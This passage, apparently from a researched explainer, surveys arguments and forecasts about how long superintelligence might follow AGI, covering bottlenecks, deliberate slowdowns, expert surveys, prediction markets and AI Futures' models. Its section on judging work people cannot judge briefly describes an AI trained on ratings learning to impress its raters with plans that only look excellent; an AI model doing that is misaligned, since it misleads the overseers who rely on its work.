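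Thorstad also doubts that any acceleration would last. He cites a well-known twentieth-century model in which the world's population grew ever faster and became infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected a peak of around 11 billion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts for a similar reason. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the program can at most double its use of the chip. AI may quickly finish the improvements it is good at and then have to wait for progress on the rest.

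Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing because whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and nobody has an agreed scale for intelligence. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in results such as chess ratings, and concludes that intelligence would probably grow slowly too. But each extra 400 rating points multiplies a chess player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

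How much these obstacles lengthen the gap depends on how far beyond AGI superintelligence is. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An AI slightly better than every human counts as a superintelligence on the Levels of AGI grid, and building one might take only a few more improvements. Building one that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts might take many more, and each would be harder to find than the last.

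AI might also run out of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the research literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also found none, but neither did the human experts' submissions contain any. Ordinary AI research consists mostly of combining and adjusting known methods, so an AI could automate much of it without inventing anything, although the supply of useful combinations may eventually run out.

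### Factories, laboratories and waiting

Better hardware, unlike better software, requires new buildings. Thorstad lists the steps: mining materials, making equipment, building plants, and generating and distributing electricity. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Genewein and colleagues agree that there is a limit to how much AI can speed up such physical work.

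If a software intelligence explosion stalled, superintelligence would have to wait for these factories. The wait might still be fairly short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which would make it about 390 times larger in five years. AI could also help build the hardware. Eli Lifland of AI Futures thinks automating chip design, chip production and the wider economy would take longer than automating software research, but that even a year might make a substantial difference.

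Research outside computing has its own delays, such as drug trials that last years, though a superintelligence would need fewer trials if it chose them better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that a fixed lag of a few years between extra AI research and the resulting technology would postpone a period of very fast progress but not prevent it. That conclusion holds for a single lag, but the delays would add up if every round of improvement needed its own factory or trial.

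### Judging work that people can't judge

To improve, an AI needs some signal that distinguishes good work from bad. A proof checker provides one in mathematics. For most other work, developers rely on human judgement, which becomes less useful as the AI surpasses humans.

Suppose an AI plans a city's flood defences, and its developers train it on engineers' ratings of its plans. At first, the engineers can spot its mistakes, so higher ratings mean better plans. Once it knows more than they do, they can no longer tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent, so further training teaches it to impress them. Testing whether its plans actually work would take a great flood, and the next one may be fifty years away.

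AI systems that improve themselves quickly would need equally fast and reliable feedback, and nobody knows how to provide it for every kind of work. Without it, self-improvement might stall, or the AI might get worse. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of the problem by hiding the scoring method and practice scores from the models on four of their research tasks. Relative to the experts, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. The human experts were also better at recognising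 when an apparent improvement was luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that.

One partial solution, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues, is to break a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can handle, then use the combined result to train a stronger system. Another, which works for some software, is to write the program so that a computer can prove it correct. Neither helps much with flood defences, where the difficulty is partly that no one knows how the river will behave.

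The gap could be long even after an intelligence explosion in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An intelligence explosion in AI research requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become far better than any person at making AI training cheaper while remaining mediocre at negotiation or town planning. Superintelligence would then not arrive until AI also excelled at the tasks with the worst feedback. However, Cunningham and colleagues think that progress on easily checked tasks may eventually spill over to the others. A more efficient learner would also need fewer examples to learn from.

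### Data, money and electricity

Developers are also running short of text. Genewein and colleagues note that models are growing faster than the supply of new writing that could improve them, and cite a forecast that useful text will run out this decade. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. But developers can let a model think for longer, keep its best answers and train the next model on those, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. This works best where a program can pick out the good answers, so overcoming the data shortage depends partly on solving the evaluation problem.

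Money is a firmer limit. If annual spending on AI hardware started at $10 billion and kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $95 trillion in ten years, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Spending growth will therefore have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

Effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year with flat spending, but only if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing computing power, so a shortage of money or electricity could slow both.

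### Slow effects and slow progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks also have good reasons to be careful with a tool that sometimes fails. Genewein and colleagues think even AGI might be a normal technology, with effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and that come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

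So far the evidence on AI's economic effects supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

But slow effects don't imply that capability rises slowly. In the year of that survey, AI proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. A company could build a superintelligence before most firms used AI even for routine work such as answering email, and that would end the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction about capability, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. By the summer of 2026 the best team of bots had drawn roughly level with professional forecasters,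 which doesn't refute the prediction, but a little more improvement could.

Slow adoption could still delay superintelligence by reducing the money available for it. Firms that find no use for AI won't pay for more of it. Revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors supply much of what the companies spend. Those investors are betting on AI's future effects, and might stop investing if the effects took forty years to appear.

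Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is a well-known argument for gradual takeoff, though not for one that is slow by ordinary standards. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at today's rate of roughly 3% it takes 23 years. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before a very good one. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, others will be mediocre at it, and people will already be using them to make money and speed up research. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

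Christiano's argument is therefore about how steep the change is, not when superintelligence arrives. A gradual takeoff could begin early and still reach superintelligence within a few years of AGI. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. As he expected, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic well before it could do all of that research. But the economy has hardly changed, even though AI is already superhuman at some valuable tasks. If that continues, superintelligence could arrive before the four-year doubling that was supposed to give warning of it.

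### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to lengthen the gap. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

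Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous, because its research and the discovery of better methods continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in AI Futures' model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

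Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants laws that include a speed limit on self-improvement. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

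A waiting period slows the feedback itself, so it does more than a delay to one training run. Lifland estimated its effect on two of AI Futures' milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI:

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

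The longer wait would add only about one and a half to three months to the gap, even on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement in a model. Measures that take effect before AGI may not lengthen the gap, since they can delay AGI and superintelligence equally.

Lifland considers the waiting period a good first step but far too short. AI Futures thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. AI Futures would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, AI Futures would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

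### Stopping and slowing

An enforced international ban could stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it held. The evaluation problem could also stop progress, but only in kinds of work where nobody can find a reliable signal of success. AI might then keep improving at mathematics and programming for decades without becoming a superintelligence under any definition that requires ability across many fields.

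A shortage of computing power could nearly halt progress only if money or electricity also ran short. If research labor is a poor substitute for computing power (a low elasticity of substitution), AI researchers would soon reach their maximum speed, then slow down year after year as new ideas became harder to find. But adding computers, which takes money and electricity, would speed them up again.

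Factory construction, laboratory trials and waiting periods could make the gap very long, even though they slow progress rather than stop it. If superintelligence took ten rounds of improvement after AGI, and each round needed new chip factories that took three years to build, the gap would be thirty years.

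## Forecasts of the time between AGI and superintelligence

The gap between AGI and superintelligence could last months or decades, and several groups have estimated it. Most forecasters, however, give a date for superintelligence rather than the length of the gap. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2035 may expect gaps of one year and nine years. To forecast the gap, a person has to suppose that AGI has arrived and estimate how much longer superintelligence will take. A government would use the date to decide how urgent the matter is today, and the gap to decide whether it can safely wait for AGI before acting.

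### From a gap to a date

An invented example shows how to combine the two forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2032 and 20% in 2040. She gives the gap between AGI and superintelligence a 30% chance of lasting one year, 30% three years and 40% ten years. If she thinks the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, she can multiply the probabilities. For instance, AGI in 2028 followed by a one-year gap has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The table gives the year of superintelligence and the probability for each combination.

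| | 1-year gap (30%) | 3-year gap (30%) | 10-year gap (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 (50%) | 2029: 15% | 2031: 15% | 2038: 20% |
| AGI in 2032 (30%) | 2033: 9% | 2035: 9% | 2042: 12% |
| AGI in 2040 (20%) | 2041: 6% | 2043: 6% | 2050: 8% |

Adding up the combinations gives a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2031, 48% by 2035 and 68% by 2038.

Her median date for AGI is 2028, and her median gap between AGI and superintelligence is three years. Her median date for superintelligence is 2038, and she thinks it only 30% likely by 2031, the sum of the first two medians. The sum is too early because AGI and the gap could each take far longer than her medians, but not much less. Adding one group's median date for AGI to another group's median gap will probably also give too early a date.

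Her assumption of independence is also doubtful, because whatever brings AGI early may also shorten the gap. If AI is good at research, it will speed up progress both before and after AGI. AI Futures found this effect in its December 2025 model. The feedback from better research taste was at least as strong as the group had assumed in its earlier work in 17% of all simulated runs, but in 35% of the runs in which AI mastered programming by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, wasn't sure the model was right about this. He reasoned that if AGI takes a long time, the world will have built up vast computing power by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

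Suppose the chances of a one-, three- or ten-year gap are 50%, 30% and 20% if AGI arrives in 2028, and 10%, 30% and 60% if it arrives later. The overall chance of each gap is the same as before. The second row below shows the result, and the third row shows the result with the two sets of chances swapped, as Kokotajlo's argument would suggest.

| How the gap depends on the date of AGI | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2038 |
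|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 30% | 48% | 68% |
| Early AGI brings a shorter gap | 40% | 52% | 62% |
| Late AGI brings a shorter gap | 20% | 44% | 74% |

A forecaster could hold the same views about AGI and the overall length of the gap and put the chance of superintelligence by 2031 at either 20% or 40%.

### What researchers said in surveys

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked experts directly about the gap. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people approached replied. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "AGI" because it might link the survey to one camp, and instead described a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 10% chance that such a machine would exist by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

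Müller and Bostrom then told people to assume that such a machine existed. They asked for the chance that, within two years and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The median answers varied a lot between the four groups they approached:

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
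| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall estimate of a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years was strongly influenced by attendees of AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. They are more likely than most people to think that AGI can be built and will lead to superintelligence. The most-cited authors put the chance at only 50%. Still, no group's median estimate for superintelligence within two years was above 15%, so expecting a rapid takeoff was a minority view even among the conference attendees.

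Müller and Bostrom had little to compare these answers with. They reprint results from four earlier polls, the first taken in 1972. Those results are about human-level machines or particular feats such as Nobel-quality research, and none include an estimate of the time from human level to something far beyond it.

AI Impacts ran larger surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave three years for a milestone, each paired with a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves, and both steps required judgement. The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of several surveys. In the 2023 survey, the date was earlier, at 2047.

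That date was for machines that outperform people at every possible task without help. For machines able to take over every human occupation, the same 2023 survey gave 2116, as AI Futures notes. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the surveyors asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year it would reach a given probability. AI Futures concludes that most of these experts had not thought much about the subject. Because a change of wording can move a date by decades, subtracting one milestone's surveyed date from another's is not a reliable way to estimate a gap that may last only a few years.

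The experts' dates for single tasks were too late in some cases and too early in others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that they expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of the best journals in 2066. AI was proving harder theorems than that in 2026. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021. In November 2026 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was still predicting that robots would do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

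### Questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Since 30 December 2021, the forecasting website Metaculus has hosted a question about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). In the second half of 2026, the median answer from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. The combined forecast was very uncertain, with a quarter of the probability below 8.45 months and a quarter above 117 months, or nearly ten years. The figures are pooled forecasts rather than market prices, because Metaculus doesn't take bets.

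The answer to the Metaculus question will be the number of months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. Metaculus counts an AI as superintelligent if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The AI may do the task itself or design another system to do it, such as a robot that beats professional footballers. This standard is lower than Bostrom's in one respect, because the AI only has to match the best humans, but it is higher than most in that it includes physical tasks.

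The median has fallen by a third in about two years. It was 42.2 months in November 2024 and 32.6 months in October 2025. Over the first of those two years, though, the median rose from 19.7 months to 22.4 for a related question about the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Each question has a few hundred forecasters, so some of the movement may come from changes in who took part.

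The Metaculus medians are also hard to reconcile. The median date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and adding the median gap of 28.1 months puts superintelligence in January 2030. But the median date for a more demanding kind of general AI was 8 November 2030. An AI that could match the best humans at everything would surely qualify as general, so it can't arrive ten months before general AI does. The mismatch arises partly because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, as in the invented example. The groups of forecasters also differ, since about 1,900 people forecast the date of general AI and fewer than a fifth as many forecast the gap.

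Manifold, a prediction market, lets users bet on whether six months or less will pass between AGI and superintelligence. It settles the bet by polling its users, without defining AGI. Each month users vote on whether weak AGI exists, where "weak" means only that it doesn't need to handle physical objects. When betting opened, a third of them thought it already did, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025. Polling avoids arguments about how to define AGI, but it measures the time between two changes of opinion. If users were slow to agree that AGI existed and quick to recognise a superintelligence, the recorded gap would be shorter than the real one.

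### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project tries to calculate the time between AGI and superintelligence from a model of AI research. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of software engineers in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year.

The group has since changed its mind twice. Its main milestone in 2025 was a superhuman coder, an AI that could do as much as a company's programmers would if there were 30 times as many of them, all as good as the best one and working 30 times as fast. With typical settings, the model behind *AI 2027* put this in January 2027. The model that replaced it in December 2025 put it in December 2031, almost five years later. AI Futures attributed about two of those years to having overestimated how much AI would help with research before the milestone. The old model left out the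 tendency of research to get harder, and it had a bug. Expecting slower growth in staff and computing power added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power needed to run experiments. Updated estimates, mainly of how fast AI was mastering longer programming tasks, added another. Changes to the model had therefore moved the forecast more than events had.

The expected gap grew as well. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 70% as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, improving research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. The new model still gave a 38% chance that the path from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be as quick as the old model's median.

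Eli Lifland of AI Futures then adjusted the output for things the model left out, such as AI that designs and builds hardware. His starting point was the Automated Coder, which can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland thought it 40% likely that going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence would take more than three years. This isn't quite a forecast of the time between AGI and superintelligence, because an Automated Coder isn't an AGI. The gap will be longer than the interval he estimated if AGI comes before the Automated Coder, and shorter if AGI comes after it but before superintelligence. In the latter case, a gap of under a year is at least 30% likely on his estimates. Kokotajlo agreed with most of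 Lifland's view of takeoff, but he trusted the model less about takeoff than about timelines because an intelligence explosion is poorly understood.

The group's dates soon started moving earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now estimated that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly shorter timelines.

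The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development a lot. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

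They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line puts SAR in July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its own model that matched METR's result, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they all rely heavily on data about one company over a short period. They would probably all be wrong if that company's recent progress turned out to be a temporary spurt.

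The November update doesn't give the group's own date for full superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than TED-AI. One of the models that Lifland and colleagues consulted, a toy model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in around a year if AI software can keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. The update does imply that the stage before superintelligence could be short. The forecasters think there is a substantial chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, which can hardly happen unless it follows SAR within months.

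### Other dates from 2026

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay is the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff, gave a forecast in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if development doesn't slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

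Patel had changed his mind by then. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His main reason was mathematics, where in about two years AI had gone from failing at school competitions to solving famous problems. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand things. He argued that a sustained search through combinations of known ideas may be enough to find such methods.

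Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about this when Patel interviewed them together later that month. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance over the next three years at 10–20%, and his median forecast for the full automation of work was 2040. Patel reports that both thought a serious plan was necessary even if the lower figure was right.

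In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took a position between theirs. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence that year as the default.

A much larger group gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters. The panel's work is fairly careful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about an AI on general sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI had to do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts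 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For superforecasters the median was 2047.

The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't reach agreement this century. Someone who held both median views would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. The institute called this milestone AGI and published no date for superintelligence.

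### Why the answers differ so much

Three of these forecasts put numbers on something like the gap, but they measure it between different points:

| Forecast | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | AI that equals a typical person in most jobs | AI that greatly surpasses everyone in most jobs | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Weakly general AI | AI that at least equals the best humans at every task | Median of 28 months |
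| Lifland, December 2025 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | AI that beats the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

Dates are also hard to compare, because two people who both say "2028" may mean different events and could disagree by years about when the same event will happen. Patel's superintelligence only has to equal the best human experts, which makes it roughly what AI Futures calls TED-AI. Mowshowitz applies the word even to an AI that can do all AI research. He also points out that people who give "timelines" may mean the time until an AI is invented, until it first has large effects in the physical world, or until humans can no longer change course.

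Definitions can't explain the largest disagreement, however. Patel expects superintelligence about twenty years before the panel expects AGI, even though his definition is more demanding. His superintelligence has to equal the best expert in every field, while the panel's AGI has to beat nine professionals out of ten. The panel also requires a reasonable price and a majority vote, but meeting those conditions would hardly take twenty years.

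Timing probably explains some of that difference. The panel answered six months before METR published its estimate and before most of the year's major proofs, and at about that time Patel's view was much closer to the panel's. The rest comes mainly from differing beliefs about the feedback from AI research. Erdil says this is also his main disagreement with both Christiano and Kokotajlo. He doubts that better AI could keep getting more out of a fixed stock of computers and data for long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. People who expect that feedback to work will forecast an early superintelligence and a short gap, while those who don't will expect progress to be delayed by the need for more computers, more data and more experience of each kind of work.

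Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom asked their four groups the same question, and the median chance of superintelligence within thirty years ranged from 50% to 90%. The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly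 a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

That is a good reason to move the panel's dates forward, but a weaker reason to favor forecasts of a short gap. Todd scored predictions about the next year or two of a trend that was already under way. Forecasts of the gap concern what happens after AI passes the human level at almost everything, and no one has yet been able to check them against the result.

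## How much less superintelligence is discussed, and where

On Metaculus, about five times as many people have forecast when general AI will arrive as have forecast how long superintelligence will take after that. This ratio measures attention directly but narrowly, because it covers a single website whose users choose which questions to answer. The imbalance could be larger or smaller among researchers, journalists, lawmakers and voters.

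The word "superintelligence" has spread quickly since 2023, and some people now use it for systems that others call AGI, or simply AI. More use of the word therefore doesn't always mean more attention to machines far beyond human ability.

### Forecasting research

Researchers have spent longer on the date of AGI, and tried more ways of estimating it, than on what follows. In December 2025 AI Futures called research on progress after the automation of AI research "even more nascent" than research on AGI timelines. It described five ways to forecast AGI: surveying experts, weighing arguments by intuition, extending the growth of AI companies' revenue, comparing computers with the brain, and extending trends on benchmarks. The brain comparison goes back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict AGI in 2010. (He later changed this to 2040.)

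AI Futures found mostly two kinds of earlier work on progress after automation: general arguments and simple calculations about whether takeoff will be fast, such as Christiano's 2018 essay, and models of a software intelligence explosion, such as Davidson and Houlden's. AI Futures was introducing its own takeoff model, so it had some reason to stress how little others had done, but it named the works it had in mind, and there were only a few.

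A review for RAND, an American public policy research organisation, has a similar emphasis. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define their subject mainly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their summary does not use the word "superintelligence", or give a definition or date for it. They do discuss what might happen after AGI, and list the speed of takeoff as one of three main causes of disagreement among forecasters, along with whether current methods can reach AGI and how quickly AI will transform society. They also recommend that independent researchers test the assumptions behind influential takeoff models. But their summary presents a fast takeoff as a reason to prepare early for AGI.

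Forecasters have paid more attention to the later stages in 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in November that people who talk about timelines now typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence. This is one well-read blogger's impression of the people he follows. His "some form" also includes an AI that does all AI research but might still be poor at other jobs. AI Futures' forecast from the same month stopped at AI that matches top experts. Forecasts therefore now usually end at AI that matches the best experts rather than the typical person, and few go further.

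### Papers, books and searches

There is no agreed count of academic papers about AGI and about superintelligence, and searching for the two terms would not produce a reliable one. AGI has its own annual conference and journal, so a search for the term would find papers published in either, whatever their topic, because the term is in the publication's name. A search for "superintelligence" would find every paper that cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, even if only once in a footnote.

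Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often a word appears in the books Google has scanned. The blog post *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025) used it to look up "superintelligence" and found the first real rise in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out. Only a few earlier books used the word, and not always about computers. One from 2000 has an index entry for "Laplace's superintelligence", an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can therefore calculate the entire future. The word dates from the 19th century, according to *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026).

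The 2014 rise is good evidence that Bostrom popularised the word, but the post gives no figures and does not chart "AGI" for comparison. A fair comparison would be difficult because "AGI" also stands for "adjusted gross income", a figure on American tax returns. Searching books, newspapers or acts of Congress for the abbreviation would return a lot of text about tax, while searching for the full phrase would miss the many articles that only use the abbreviation. Web search data have the same flaw, and searches for "AGI" probably rise every spring when Americans file their taxes.

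Journalists' descriptions suggest that "superintelligence" became more prominent during 2026. In March, the headline of *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) called AGI "the most important term in tech". In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) called superintelligence "the latest tech buzzword". Two articles can't replace a count of news stories, but they fit what companies and politicians were saying in those months.

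### Other names for superhuman AI

People can discuss superintelligence without using the word. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter asked whether anyone should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". That is a fair description of superintelligence, but the word appears only in the letter's references, in the title of Bostrom's book.

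Dario Amodei avoided both terms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by writing about "powerful AI". He meant an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Together, these copies might well qualify as a superintelligence under Genewein and colleagues' definition. "Transformative AI", a common term among AI risk researchers, means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the term is defined by effects, it covers both a superintelligence and a much weaker system that people use everywhere.

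Even the term "AGI" often covers superhuman systems. In a February 2023 post about its plans for AGI, OpenAI warned about "a misaligned superintelligent AGI". Sarma and colleagues relate their definition of AGI to the one in large surveys of AI researchers, which is a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Such a machine counts as a superintelligence on the Levels of AGI grid, so some of the best-known AGI forecasts are forecasts of superintelligence by at least one published definition.

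Before about 2025, all these examples would have made superintelligence look more neglected in a word count than it was.

### How companies took up the word

For most of the 2010s, the most ambitious AI companies said they were building AGI. Kahn reports that DeepMind was the first company to make AGI a business goal, and that Shane Legg put the phrase on the front page of the company's first business plan in 2010. OpenAI adopted the same goal when it started in 2015.

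OpenAI began to write about AI beyond AGI in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, its chief executive, and two colleagues published a post on the governance of superintelligence, which they described as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In July the company created a Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. The company said it chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability.

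OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left. A month later, Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

In a January 2025 blog post called "Reflections", Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense and was beginning to aim at superintelligence. Around the same time, he told Bloomberg News that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

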